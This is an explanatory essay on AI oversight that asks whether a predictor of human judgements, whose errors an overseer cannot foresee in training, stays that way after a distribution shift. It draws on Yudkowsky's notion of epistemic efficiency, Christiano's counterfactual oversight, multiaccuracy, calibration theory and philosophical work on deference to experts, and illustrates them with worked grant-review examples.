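# Whether a predictor whose errors an overseer could not foresee in training stays that way in deployment

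## What it means that an overseer cannot predict a predictor's errors

An estimator is epistemically efficient relative to an observer when the observer cannot predict whether the estimates will be too high or too low. The term is used in AI alignment, the study of how to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems act as people intend. Some alignment proposals have an AI act on its own estimate of what a particular person would think of an action, because asking the person every time would take too long. An overseer must then decide whether to rely on these estimates. If the overseer cannot predict the direction of the errors, adjusting the estimates will not improve them on average, which is a fairly good reason to leave them alone.

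It is less clear how far the reason extends. Developers train and check such a system on one set of situations and then use it in another, where it may well be less accurate. Its accuracy could fall while its errors stay just as hard to foresee, and the overseer would then not know which way to correct its predictions.

The predictor is the system that estimates a human's judgement. The overseer is the person or group that decides, with whatever tools they have, whether to rely on it. The residual is the human's actual judgement minus the predictor's estimate. For example, on a scale from 0 to 1, if the human's rating is 0.6 and the estimate is 0.8, the residual is −0.2.

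### Yudkowsky's definition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, described epistemic efficiency on Arbital, an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI alignment that he helped found. The Arbital article *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an agent as epistemically efficient relative to you, within a domain, if you cannot predict directional biases in its estimates. Its estimates can still be wrong. A superintelligence (a system far better than any human at every cognitive task) may not know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star, but it would be strange for us to believe in advance that it will overestimate the number by 10%. It could follow the same reasoning that led us to expect the overestimate, and lower its estimate accordingly.

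Short-term asset prices are the closest familiar example. Economists who accept the efficient-markets hypothesis think that nobody can reliably forecast 10% moves in the share prices of large American companies over a month. Prices still turn out wrong, sometimes badly, and sharp corrections follow, but people cannot reliably predict those corrections. If someone makes steady money by selling options according to a simple rule, Arbital recommends suspecting that the options will one day lose enough to wipe out all the gains.

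The definition is relative to both an observer and a domain. The claim about prices covers heavily traded shares over a month and implies nothing about thinly traded ones over a decade. Yudkowsky's chess example shows why the observer matters, though he gives it for instrumental efficiency, a companion notion about choosing strategies instead of making estimates. An ordinary player should assume that a modern chess program makes no mistake the player could recognise as one. He exempts an International Grandmaster with hours to think, and the exemption depends on the time as much as the title.

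An agent that was efficient relative to all of humanity in every domain would almost surely be superintelligent, and Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* lists efficiency relative to human civilization among the thresholds at which AI systems might start to pose new safety problems. Claims about predictors of human judgement can be much weaker. An unsigned comment under Yudkowsky's definition proposes assuming, as a first step, something like efficiency relative to an average college graduate. Another unsigned comment, under the list of thresholds, points out that Yudkowsky often describes the safety problems as hard precisely for agents that are not yet efficient, especially in predicting human behaviour. General ability in an AI therefore does not guarantee efficiency in this domain, so even the weaker claim needs an argument.

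Efficiency has a different source in each example. In a market, traders who foresee a rise buy until the price has risen and no foreseeable rise is left. The superintelligence supposedly corrects itself, which according to Arbital requires the ability to learn a model of the world at least as predictively accurate as any that a human or human institution uses. A predictor trained on past ratings has no traders to correct it and may be unable to reproduce every line of thought open to its overseer. If it is efficient, that is probably because training removed, in the situations it covered, the errors that the overseer could have spotted.

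### Acting on a predicted judgement

By the end of 2015, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had proposed a way to supervise machines that make more decisions than people can review. In Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, he compares it with the usual options: a machine that runs unsupervised, one that does what a human tells it, and one that a human watches and may override. In his proposal, whenever the system needs human feedback, it first flips a biased coin that comes up heads 0.001% of the time, or once in 100,000 flips. If the coin comes up heads, the system sends the case and its context to a human, who may take minutes or hours over it and may answer long after the decision. Whichever way the coin lands, the system predicts what feedback the human would eventually give if it came up heads, and proceeds as if the human had given it. A fleet of machines making a million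 decisions a day would send about ten decisions to a person.

The rare real consultations keep the human in practice and supply training data, which a weak predictor needs a lot of and a strong one could partly replace with other knowledge about the person. They also make a counterfactual question checkable. As long as the predictor cannot tell which way the coin will land, "what would the human say?" amounts to "given heads, what will the human say?", and the human's actual answer is available whenever the coin lands heads.

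Predicting the overseer's judgements lets one person oversee many machines without holding up their decisions. The predicted judgement can also be the one that the human would reach after hours of thought instead of seconds. But the predictor can also make mistakes. Christiano observes that with a strong predictor, any failure of the system traces back either to the predictor or to something that would also have gone wrong under real human oversight. The predictor's errors are therefore the whole of the added risk, at least if the rest of the system works as intended. Yudkowsky (2015) had reservations about that condition and about how accurate such predictions would be at the most critical moments.

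Christiano extended the idea to approval-directed agents. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, an agent named Arthur estimates the rating that a human named Hugh would give each available action "if he considered it at length", and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Predicted judgement therefore governs everything Arthur does, and an overseer could use any knowledge of the direction of Arthur's errors. If Hugh can tell that Arthur overrates plans of a certain kind, he can mark them down. If he can't foresee the direction of the errors, his own best estimate of what he would say is the same as Arthur's, and adopting Arthur's estimate for this reason is deference.

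An overseer can defer to a system's estimate without wanting the system to act on it, as one of Christiano's examples shows. Arthur, the system, must decide whether to drive across a bridge. It puts the chance of collapse at 1% and assumes that Hugh, its overseer, knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, the expected rating for driving across is 0.99, so Arthur drives. If the 1% is exactly right, this estimate is 0.01 too low for 99 of every 100 such bridges and 0.99 too high for the other one, so the errors average zero. Hugh cannot improve on 0.99, but he should still want Arthur to take the detour, because a collapse would be far worse than losing a few minutes. Christiano's remedy is to change the ratings so that crossing wrongly gets a very bad mark and excess caution gets only a slightly bad one.

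The bridge also clarifies what "direction" means. An observer who always bets that the estimate is slightly too low will win ninety-nine bets in a hundred but only break even, because the one loss cancels the gains, much as it does for the seller of options. In one sense, this observer predicts the sign of the error very well. But efficiency depends on whether they can foresee an error that remains after averaging, because only that kind gives them reason to change the estimate.

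### How deployment can differ from training

A distribution shift is any difference between the situations in a predictor's training and those in its deployment, even if only in how often each kind occurs. One of Christiano's examples is a system that buys assets. We can suppose that its overseer would rate each proposed purchase from 0 to 1.

In training, foreign bonds made up 2% of the proposed purchases. In deployment they make up 40%, but the overseer would rate any given bond as before. This is a covariate shift, in which the frequencies of situations change while the human's judgement of each one stays the same.

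Now suppose the mix of purchases stays the same, but a legal scandal changes the overseer's mind. The overseer now gives 0.3 to a purchase that would once have earned 0.8, even though the predictor receives the same description of it, word for word. This is a judgement shift, in which the human judges the same described situation differently than before.

A judgement shift can happen without anyone changing their mind. Yudkowsky imagines a row of ten barrels that the human can look into and the AI cannot. The first nine hold red balls, and each time the human says "red". The tenth holds white balls. The AI predicts "red" again, which the human considers a gross blunder, although it was a sensible guess from the record. Nothing in the predictor's inputs sets the tenth barrel apart, yet the human's judgement differs. The colour of the balls is side information, meaning something the overseer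 knows about the case that is missing from the predictor's inputs. An overseer who has looked into the barrel can foresee the error and its direction. If the overseer has not looked, the predictor is just as wrong, but it stays efficient relative to that overseer because they cannot foresee the error.

Which kind of shift occurs therefore depends on what the description includes. If the AI had a camera over the barrels, the white balls would appear in its inputs as a new kind of situation, which is a covariate shift, and a predictor that understood how the human uses colour words might handle it easily. Christiano says one advantage of his scheme is that predicted answers can change with the environment, assuming the predictor knows about the change and can work out how the human would respond. In the barrels example, the predictor does not know about the change.

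The way developers elicit a judgement can also shift it. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, Christiano worries that thinking for a long time might change a person's priorities or convince them that they are living in a simulation, though he expects little divergence over a few hours. If developers collect ratings after ten minutes' thought, then have the system act on the rating that a month's thought would yield, they have built a judgement shift into the design, possibly a large one.

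### When the overseer is the person predicted

In these proposals the overseer may be the same person whose judgement the system predicts, which seems to undermine the definition. Hugh can always find out what he would say by considering the case for a few hours, and he then knows the exact size and sign of the predictor's error. If this counts as predicting the error, only a predictor that is never wrong can be efficient relative to him.

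We should count only the errors that the overseer can foresee with little effort, before giving a considered judgement, because an overseer who has already done that work has no reason to defer to the predictor. The test is whether Hugh, the overseer, can tell from five minutes with a summary of the case that the predictor's estimate of his later verdict is too high. Suppose he glances at a proposal and feels uneasy, and the predictor estimates his considered rating at 0.9. If his unease tended to go with ratings below the estimate in past comparisons, he has grounds to lower the 0.9, and the predictor was not efficient relative to Hugh's five-minute judgement. If his unease went with errors in no particular direction, 0.9 is still the best available estimate of his considered rating, despite his unease.

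A claim that a predictor is efficient therefore has to specify both the observer and the time and resources the observer has. The same predictor may be efficient relative to Hugh with five minutes, but not relative to Hugh with an hour, a colleague and a good search engine. If the overseer gets better tools, the predictor can stop being efficient even though neither it nor the world has changed.

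Christiano suggested testing this by recording the context of a decision and then checking whether the AI or a human better predicts the result of an extended deliberation. He thought that even a weak predictor might do better than a person who decides in a hurry or under emotional pressure. The comparison is sensible, though running it soundly is a statistical problem in its own right. However, it tests only accuracy, and a predictor can be more accurate than a human without being efficient. Explaining why requires a more exact definition of efficiency.

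### The exact version

Let x be the description of a situation that the predictor receives, y the human's considered judgement, and f(x) the predictor's estimate of y. Both y and f(x) are between 0 and 1. The residual is r = y − f(x). Let P be the distribution of situations and judgements in training, and E[·] the average under P.

The overseer's powers go in as a test class C. This is a set of functions c(x) with values between −1 and 1, one for each rule that the overseer could apply, within the budget, to guess at residuals. A value near 1 is a confident guess that the estimate is too low, a value near −1 that it is too high, and 0 is no opinion. If the overseer has side information, the rules need to take that as an input as well. The predictor is efficient to tolerance a on P, relative to C, if

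|E[c(x)·r]| ≤ a for every c in C.

The product c(x)·r is positive when the guess and the residual have the same sign, so its average measures how well the rule tracks the errors. If the rules are bounded and a rare, large error in one direction offsets many small ones in the other, as at the bridge, the average is zero, as it should be. The puzzle about Hugh arises here too. If C contained the residual itself as a rule, the condition would become E[r²] ≤ a, which bounds the squared error and no longer concerns foresight.

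Why this average and not some other measure? Because it fixes how much an overseer could gain by intervening. Suppose that the overseer amends each estimate by adding t·c(x), for some number t. The new residual is r − t·c(x), and the new mean squared error is

E[(r − t·c)²] = E[r²] − 2t·E[c·r] + t²·E[c²].

As long as the rule is not zero everywhere, this is a parabola in t with its lowest point at t = E[c·r] / E[c²]. At that point the squared error has fallen by

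(E[c·r])² / E[c²].

So if E[c·r] is zero for every rule in the class, no correction the overseer knows how to make will improve the predictions on average. This is the sense in which an efficient predictor deserves deference.

With a positive tolerance the guarantee is weaker, especially for rules that apply to few cases. The gain is then at most a² / E[c²], and E[c²] is small for such rules. Suppose that foreign bonds make up 2% of the asset buyer's training cases and that the predictor overrates them by 0.3 on average. The rule "foreign bonds are overrated" has E[c·r] = 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006 (counting c as −1 on the bonds and 0 elsewhere), so the predictor passes at a tolerance of 0.01. Yet the overseer can predict that the estimate for the next foreign bond will be too high, and by how much. The predictor would fail the condition only if its average error on the bonds exceeded 0.5. It passes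 because correcting the bonds would lower the overall squared error on the training distribution by only 0.02 × 0.3² = 0.0018. Guaranteeing the property for each group separately requires dividing E[c·r] by the group's share of the cases, which calls for a far smaller tolerance and correspondingly more data.

The gain formula also gives a way to construct a predictor with this property. Starting from any predictor, we look for a rule in C whose average product with the residual exceeds a in absolute value. If there is one, we apply its best correction to the predictor and repeat. Since E[c²] is at most 1, each correction lowers the squared error by more than a². The squared error starts at no more than 1, so the process must stop in fewer than 1/a² steps, or 400 when a is 0.05, and at that point no rule in C has an edge. Every step uses only averages under P.

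### Multiaccuracy and outcome indistinguishability

Computer scientists arrived at the same condition from other directions. They call a predictor multiaccurate for a given collection of groups if its average estimate within each group is close to the average outcome there. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, uses a slightly more general form in its work on estimating mathematical quantities. An estimator f of a quantity Y is accurate with respect to a variable X if E[(Y − f)·X] = 0, and multiaccurate if this holds for every X in some set. When the condition holds for X, adding a multiple of X to the estimate cannot improve it. Ordinary linear regression satisfies the condition for its regressors. Apart from the tolerance and the bound on the rules, ARC's definition is the one above with X in place of c(x).

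The contest between AI and human missed that a less accurate overseer can still know exactly what the predictor lacks, as a small example of ARC's shows. Let the quantity be Y = 2u + 3v, where u and v are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The predictor estimates f = 3v, which has the correct average and a mean squared error of 4. Its error, r = Y − f = 2u, is uncorrelated with its estimates. An overseer who knows only u estimates 2u, with a mean squared error of 9, so the predictor wins the contest. But the predictor is still far from efficient relative to this overseer. Since E[u·r] = 2 and E[u²] = 1, using u to correct the predictor's estimate reduces its mean squared error by 2²/1 = 4, which is the entire error.

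In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) ask what it can mean for an algorithm to give one person a probability of something that happens once, such as surviving five years after a diagnosis. They judge the algorithm's estimates by whether inspection can refute them. Suppose a medical board receives patients' files with outcomes attached. The outcomes are either real or simulated from the algorithm's estimates, so that a patient with an estimate of 0.7 appears as a survivor with probability 0.7. A distinguisher is a procedure that takes a file with its outcome and outputs yes or no. The algorithm is outcome indistinguishable, for a family of distinguishers and a tolerance ε, if each distinguisher's probability of outputting yes differs by at most ε between real and simulated outcomes.

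Let the outcome be the human's approval, 1 for yes and 0 for no, and let f(x) be the estimated probability of approval. For a distinguisher A, let A(x,1) be its answer when the outcome is approval and A(x,0) its answer otherwise. The difference between its rates of yes on real and on simulated outcomes is E[(A(x,1) − A(x,0))·r], where r is the residual. A(x,1) − A(x,0) is a function of x between −1 and 1, so it is a rule c(x), and ε corresponds to a. Dwork and colleagues establish the corresponding equivalence between multiaccuracy and the most basic version of their notion, in which the board sees files and outcomes but not the estimates.

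Dwork and colleagues define three more demanding versions. In the first, the board sees the estimate for each file. In the second, it can also query the program about patients of its own choosing, and in the third it can read the code. An overseer deciding whether to rely on a particular estimate could use a rule such as "whenever it gives 0.95, it is overconfident", so the rules in C should normally be allowed to depend on f(x) as well as x. Allowing queries can greatly increase the size of the predictor needed. For a board that sees only files and estimates, a suitable predictor always exists whose size grows only in proportion to the size of the tests and to 1/ε². Against tests that can query the program, the predictor they construct grows exponentially in 1/ε². They also prove, under plausible assumptions in complexity theory, that for some problems no predictor of modest size will do,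 even though the tests are simple. They conclude that auditors of criminal-risk software should get query access. Similarly, a predictor that looks efficient to an overseer who only reads its outputs may not be efficient relative to the same overseer with permission to query it.

The paper's main contribution is to separate efficiency clearly from accuracy. Suppose that nature has settled every outcome in advance, 1 for half of all individuals and 0 for the other half, and that no efficient procedure can tell the halves apart. A predictor that says 1/2 for everyone then passes every test in the family, yet it is off by 1/2 in every case. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that their results show one can learn an incorrect model that efficient inspection cannot expose. In the gain formula, the squared error is 1/4, and no available rule recovers any of it. An overseer given a list of who belongs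 to which half could use the rule "too low on these, too high on those", which has E[c·r] = 1/2 and E[c²] = 1, for a gain of the full 1/4. The same predictor, with the same errors, is therefore efficient relative to an overseer without the list but not relative to one who has it.

### An estimator that cannot predict its own errors

ARC has also proposed the principle of unpredictable errors, which is easy to confuse with epistemic efficiency because of its name. It concerns the heuristic estimator, a hypothetical algorithm that takes a mathematical expression Y and a set of arguments Π about it and returns a best guess, written G(Y | Π). For example, Y might be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 to 120. With no arguments, the sensible guess is 20 × 4.5 = 90. Given a computation that the sixth digit of √101 is 5, the guess becomes 90.5. Under this principle, the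 estimator should not be able to predict the direction of its own errors, because it should already have adjusted its guess for any error it could predict. An ideal Bayesian reasoner likewise cannot predict which way new evidence will move a belief.

The party who fails to foresee the error is the estimator itself in ARC's principle and an outside overseer in Yudkowsky's definition, and one may foresee an error that the other can't. A predictor with no information about a new sanctions law cannot foresee that it will overrate foreign bonds, but an overseer who reads the newspaper can. Conversely, a system may have information showing that its own estimate is too high, while the overseer has no idea. The system would still be efficient relative to the overseer, but that would not be reassuring.

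ARC tried two ways of making its principle exact. The first requires the estimator's estimate of its own error to be zero: G(Y − G(Y | Π) | Π) = 0. An algorithm could satisfy this by recognising questions about its own output and returning zero, and the condition does little to determine the estimates in simple cases. The second replaces the outer G with an average over a distribution of expressions, which gives the accuracy condition E[(Y − f)·X] = 0 again. For one natural problem, the expected product of many correlated normal variables, ARC showed that computing the exact weights for combining two easily computed partial answers would be enough to solve 3SAT, which computer scientists believe has no efficient solution. For another, the permanent of a matrix, the accurate combination of three simple estimates can absurdly be negative even when every entry of the matrix is positive or zero.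 A natural alternative estimate avoids this but satisfies none of the accuracy conditions. ARC concluded that accuracy is not the right formalization of its principle, and left open what the right one is.

That verdict is a weaker objection to the overseer-relative definition than it may seem, because ARC had a different purpose. ARC wanted a single algorithm that would reason acceptably about any formal expression from any set of arguments. A condition that forces peculiar estimates, or that nobody can compute, is a poor guide for that purpose. An overseer has a given predictor, a limited stock of rules and a distribution of cases, and wants to know whether any of the rules would improve the estimates. The average of c(x)·r is enough to determine this for squared error and for the distribution used to compute the average.

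## How accuracy and efficiency can change separately after a shift

Deployment changes the distribution over which those averages are taken. The predictor may become less accurate, and some rule in C may begin to track its errors. Either can happen without the other, so a shift has four possible outcomes.

Suppose a research foundation has a predictor that estimates whether its reviewer would approve a grant proposal, with approval counted as 1 and rejection as 0. The overseer is a programme officer who spends five minutes on a summary of each proposal before deciding whether to rely on the prediction. In training, the predictor gave half of the proposals a 0.95 probability of approval and the other half 0.05. It was right 95% of the time at both levels, and the officer could not tell which 5% it had got wrong.

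The predictor stays both accurate and efficient if the foundation opens the programme to a neighbouring country whose applicants work on the same topics and write very similar proposals.

A predictor can lose efficiency while its accuracy stays the same. Suppose the trustees introduce a budget ceiling, and the reviewer starts rejecting every proposal above it. The predictor's inputs do not include the ceiling. If 5% of proposals exceed it, and the predictor gives each of these a 0.95 chance of approval but is right about everything else, it is still right 95% of the time and its mean squared error is still 0.0475. A check of accuracy alone would therefore find nothing wrong. But the officer knows about the ceiling, and she can cut the mean squared error to 0.0025 by changing the estimates for those proposals to 0.05.

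The foundation might instead begin to consider proposals for new laboratory buildings, which the reviewer nearly always rejects. The predictor's training included none of these, and it gives most of them 0.95 because the applicants are eminent. Accuracy falls. Efficiency also falls, because the officer has heard the reviewer complain about buildings for years and can tell that the predictions are too high. The errors are serious, but she can correct them.

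Finally, accuracy can fall while efficiency holds. The foundation invites projects that combine archaeology with genetics, and the reviewer's verdict depends on whether the two halves of a project fit together. Neither the predictor nor the officer has enough information to determine this. The predictor now gives estimates of 0.70 or 0.30 and is right 70% of the time, and the officer can't tell which 30% of its predictions are wrong. The predictor's estimate is still her best guess about any verdict, but it is much less accurate than before.

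### Why errors can grow without becoming foreseeable

Verdicts on the new proposals may be harder for anyone to predict. Foster and Hart (2022) point out in *Calibeating* that if it rains each day with an independent probability of one half, no forecasting method can achieve a long-run mean squared error below 1/4. A reviewer who is undecided about a new field may be nearly as unpredictable. Every observer then becomes less accurate, and a better overseer would not help.

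A shared blind spot is different, because the information exists but both parties miss it. Suppose that the officer forms her own estimate h of the verdict, and we ask whether her disagreement with the predictor, h − f, says anything about the residual. Write e = f − y for the predictor's error and g = h − y for hers. Since h − f = g − e and r = −e,

E[(h − f)·r] = E[e²] − E[g·e].

If both kinds of error average zero, the officer's disagreement doesn't help correct the predictor exactly when the correlation between their errors equals the predictor's root-mean-square error divided by the officer's. That correlation is 0.5 if her errors are typically twice as large as the predictor's, and 1 if they are equally large. ARC's overseer, who knew only u, could correct a more accurate predictor because their errors were uncorrelated.

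Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, measured the correlation between the errors of human forecasters and those of two OpenAI language models, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. The correlation was 0.963 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, and 0.216 when the task was to predict effect sizes in 43 social science survey experiments.

Assuming that errors average zero, we can apply the condition above to their figures. In the survey experiments, the mean squared errors were 0.0285 for the models and 0.0104 for the humans. For the models to be efficient relative to these forecasters, the correlation would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. Moving the models' predictions about four-fifths of the way towards the human ones would have cut the models' mean squared error to roughly 0.009. On ForecastBench, where the errors were 0.451 for the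 models and 0.514 for the humans, the condition requires a correlation of about 0.94. The measured value is close to this, so the human forecasts would have added very little to the models'.

An overseer who shares the models' blind spot can't foresee their errors by intuition, but might still foresee them from a good record of outcomes. The best correction based on the human forecasts alone reduced those forecasts' error from 0.514 to 0.154, so much of that error was systematic, and someone with such a record could have removed it. The same is probably true of the models' errors, since they closely matched the human ones. Immediately after a shift, though, there are no records for the new situations.

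Byun and Wilder also studied a person who does not know how closely an AI's predictions track the truth, as is normal after a shift. She can be sure that combining the predictions with her own judgement will do better than her judgement alone if the predictions track the truth at least a little and their errors are not positively correlated with hers. Some positive correlation is tolerable, but less as her own judgement improves. If she knew exactly how the predictions related to the truth, she could benefit from any new information in them. Byun and Wilder tried to break the correlation with prompts, for instance by telling the models to argue against the obvious answer, but only one combination of prompt and task turned it negative.

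The overseer's experience can also go out of date. The officer may have learned that the predictor overrates proposals with vague budgets, and her rule may have tracked the residual fairly well. But the archaeologists who work with geneticists all write vague budgets, and the reviewer does not mind. Her rule no longer tracks the residual, even though the errors are larger. In this way, a predictor that was inefficient relative to her can become efficient without improving.

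Efficiency after a shift is therefore rather weak evidence about the predictor, since it may only reflect how little the overseer knows. The causes also call for different remedies. A colleague trained in both archaeology and genetics might see at once which projects are coherent, but that training won't help if the reviewer is choosing almost at random.

### The size of an error and its direction

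The officer may know only that the predictor has become less accurate. Whether this helps her depends on what the predictor estimates.

Suppose the reviewer gives each proposal a score between 0 and 1, and the predictor estimates that score. Its estimates were typically off by 0.1 for the older kinds of proposal, and they are off by 0.3 for the new ones, too high as often as too low. When it estimates 0.5 for a new proposal, the officer should expect a score near 0.2 or near 0.8. She knows a lot about the size of the error, but her best single estimate is still 0.5. She could also know that the estimates run 0.02 too low on average and have no idea how large the individual errors are. The size and direction of the errors are independent here, except near the ends of the scale. An estimate of 0.95 cannot be 0.3 too low, so if it is off by that much, it is too high.

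A probability of approval is always in that position, because the outcome can only be 0 or 1. Suppose that the predictor gives some group of proposals the probability p, and that the reviewer approves a fraction q of them. The mean squared error in the group is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² + q(1 − 2p).

Unless p is exactly one half, the officer can solve this for q. She can therefore use the size of the errors to work out the average residual, q − p, including its sign. If p is one half, the squared error is 1/4 whatever the reviewer does, so she can't use it to find q.

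Now suppose that when the new proposals arrived, the predictor had gone on giving 0.95 and 0.05. The usual measure of accuracy for probabilities is the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better. In training, when the predictor was right 95% of the time, its score was

0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95² = 0.0475.

Once it is right only 70% of the time, the score becomes

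0.70 × 0.05² + 0.30 × 0.95² = 0.2725.

The reviewer in this example approves half of all proposals, so always forecasting one half would give a Brier score of 0.25. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) requires a useful forecast to score better than always forecasting the average frequency, and this one no longer does.

Yet the predictor still sorts proposals into likelier and less likely ones. If the officer knows that it is now right 70% of the time, she can shade 0.95 down to 0.70 and 0.05 up to 0.30. The score is then

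0.70 × 0.30² + 0.30 × 0.70² = 0.21.

The overseer has improved the predictions without knowing which ones are wrong, so the unshaded predictor was not efficient relative to her. The rule that high estimates are too high and low ones too low has an average product of 0.25 with the residual. By the gain formula, it recovers 0.25² = 0.0625, the full difference between 0.2725 and 0.21.

Foster and Hart describe the same split in general terms. A forecaster sorts days into bins and labels each bin with a probability. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration score, which measures how far the labels are from the actual frequencies, and a refinement score, which measures how mixed the outcomes are within each bin. Relabelling the bins can remove only the calibration part. In training, the predictor's labels were correct, so its score of 0.0475 was all refinement. After the shift, 0.0625 of its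 score is calibration and 0.21 is refinement. The total rose by 0.225, and relabelling can remove a little over a quarter of that increase. To remove any of the rest, the officer would have to tell good predictions from bad ones within a bin.

If a predictor lowered its own confidence to 0.70 and 0.30, an officer who knows only how often it is wrong could not improve on its estimates. The predictor would be far less accurate than in training but still efficient relative to her. This might not hold for an overseer who knows more, because correct labels protect only against rules that use the estimate alone. The predictor in Dwork and colleagues' example, which gave everyone 1/2, also had a correct label, yet an overseer with the list could foresee every error.

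The officer doesn't need to know the new error rate exactly, but she does need to know that errors have become more frequent than the estimates imply. Even a small change, from 0.95 to 0.90 and from 0.05 to 0.10, lowers the score from 0.2725 to 0.25. Overshooting to 0.60 and 0.40 lowers it to 0.22.

The exact definition of efficiency does not account for this. The rule "confident estimates are too confident" is simple enough to belong in any reasonable test class, so by that definition the predictor stopped being efficient as soon as its accuracy fell and its confidence did not. An officer who has noticed nothing could apply the rule, but she has no reason to prefer it to the opposite one. In Yudkowsky's informal sense, the predictor is still efficient, because she cannot predict its errors. The two senses mostly coincide during training, because she can learn from past verdicts which rules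 work. After a shift they may differ until new verdicts come in. This is probably the most dangerous version of the case, because the predictor is overconfident and nobody has grounds to apply the simple rule that would correct it.

Foster and Hart prove that a simple procedure can make this correction automatically in the long run. It replaces each forecast with the average outcome on earlier occasions when the forecaster gave that same forecast. Over time this lowers the Brier score by at least the calibration part, even if an adversary chooses the sequence of events. But the guarantee covers the whole record, and a long stretch of well-calibrated forecasts before a shift makes the procedure slow to adjust. Suppose it has the real verdicts for 1,000 old proposals forecast at 0.95, of which the reviewer approved 950, and for 100 new ones, of which the reviewer approved 70. The running average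 is 1,020 out of 1,100, or about 0.93, when it should be 0.70. Discarding the old verdicts would fix this, but the overseer would first have to know that something had changed.

### Adopting an estimate and acting on it

Suppose the foundation loses 20 whenever the officer treats a wrong prediction of the verdict as real, and 2 whenever she asks the reviewer. At an error rate of 5%, the expected loss from acting on a prediction is 0.05 × 20 = 1, so she should act on it. At 30%, the expected loss is 6, so she should ask. The two options break even at an error rate of 10%.

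She has no better guess than the predictor's in either situation. If she reversed its verdicts after the shift, she would be wrong 70% of the time. As in the bridge example, she can adopt the estimate without wanting to act on it, but here the right action has changed because accuracy fell.

If the predictor reports 0.70, the officer can calculate the expected loss of 6 from that estimate, and she asks. If it still reports 0.95, the same calculation gives an expected loss of 1, so she acts and loses 6 on average. A bare verdict or a point estimate of a score gives her no such warning, even if it is perfectly efficient, because errors can have any spread around a correct average. She would need a separate estimate of the spread, which could also be wrong after a shift. Christiano's original scheme, which proceeds as if the human had given the predicted feedback, has this weakness unless the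 feedback itself allows for doubt.

*Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) gives an exact connection between estimates and actions. If someone always takes the action that would be best if the forecast were true, her regret is how much smaller her loss would have been with the best single response to each forecast value, chosen in hindsight. With the overconfident predictor, the officer acts at a loss of 6 when asking would have meant a loss of 2, so her regret is 4 per proposal. The paper proves that forecasts are calibrated in the long run if and only if this regret goes to zero for every bounded way of valuing outcomes. The overseer does not have to tell the forecaster what the losses are.

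This is a strong reason to want calibrated probabilities, but having no regret is a modest standard. A forecaster who gives 50% every day also meets it if it rains on half of the days. When the predictor reports a calibrated 0.70, the officer has no regret, but she now loses 2 on each new proposal instead of 1. She also sends all of them to the reviewer, which defeats the purpose of having a predictor.

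### What philosophers require of an expert

The philosophical debate about when to adopt another's opinion bears on both halves of the officer's problem. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) says that you treat someone as an expert if, on learning that their probability for something is x, you make yours x as well. Deferring to the predictor in this sense requires you to expect its residuals to average zero among all the cases that receive a given estimate.

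Elga distinguishes two assumptions behind such deference: that the expert has all your relevant information, and that she responds to it well. In his example, a weather forecaster might know plenty of meteorology but be drunk, or she might be sober but unaware that you have been secretly seeding the clouds. In the second case, you should not adopt her 5% chance of rain, but you can still adopt the probability she would give if she knew about the seeding. Elga calls this treating her as a guru.

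The budget ceiling is like the cloud seeding example in that the officer has information the predictor lacks. She could try adding the ceiling to the predictor's inputs instead of correcting the estimates herself. But Elga's rule assumes complete confidence in the adviser's judgement, which is hard to justify when an input is unlike anything in training. If no description in training mentioned a ceiling, nobody has checked how the predictor responds to one. For the archaeology projects, the officer has no extra information to add.

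Elga thinks that complete deference is rarely reasonable. If his forecaster were confident of snow, he would believe her, but if she were confident that it would rain eggplants, he would conclude that she was crazy. *Preemptive Authority*, a paper on deference to experts, gives the same example with millstones and notes that most philosophers share the intuition. An overseer can similarly reject estimates that look absurd, but this catches only errors whose direction the overseer can already see. It misses a probability of 0.95 for a project whose halves do not fit together, because that estimate looks like any other 0.95. After a shift, an overseer with outdated experience can also reject a correct estimate because it seems outrageous.

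*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) proposes a different test, in which you defer to an expert if you would rather have any decision made with the expert's probabilities than with your own. Its slogan is "deferring opinions is deferring decisions", but the test is mostly compatible with the distinction between adopting an estimate and acting on it, because the expert supplies only the probabilities, while the values and the list of options remain yours. Asking the reviewer can be one of those options. In the officer's example, a predictor that gives 0.70 passes because its probabilities lead to asking, as she would wish. The one that keeps giving 0.95 fails because its probabilities lead to acting, with an expected loss of 6, compared with 2 for asking every time. The test therefore rules out handing decisions to an overconfident predictor, and it never supports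 acting on a bare verdict.

Dorst and colleagues prove that the test is equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust, which requires that if you learn the expert's estimate of any quantity is at least t, your own estimate should be at least t too. The officer doesn't meet this condition with the overconfident predictor, because when she learns that its estimate is at least 0.95, she should put the probability of approval at only 0.70. Their proof of equivalence covers experts you would trust on every subject. For a limited subject, such as one reviewer's verdicts, they prove that willingness to hand over the decisions implies trust, and they conjecture the converse.

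Dorst and colleagues also show that a better Brier score is not enough for trust, and one of their examples can be adapted to proposals. Suppose the officer gives a certain type of proposal a 40% chance of approval. The predictor gives either 0.9 or 0.4, equally often, and the reviewer approves 80% of the proposals at 0.9 and none of those at 0.4. The predictor's expected Brier score is 0.165 and the officer's is 0.24, so the predictor is more accurate by this measure. But suppose a wrong act means a loss of 20 and asking means a loss of 3. When the predictor gives 0.9, the expected loss from acting appears to be 2, so acting looks better than asking. The true expected loss is 4, so the officer would do better to ask every time. Dorst and colleagues find that, for any single quantity, trusting an expert corresponds to expecting the expert to be more accurate on every reasonable measure of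 accuracy, and the Brier score is only one of these. An overseer who has checked that the predictor beats her on average squared error has therefore not yet shown that she should act on its probabilities.

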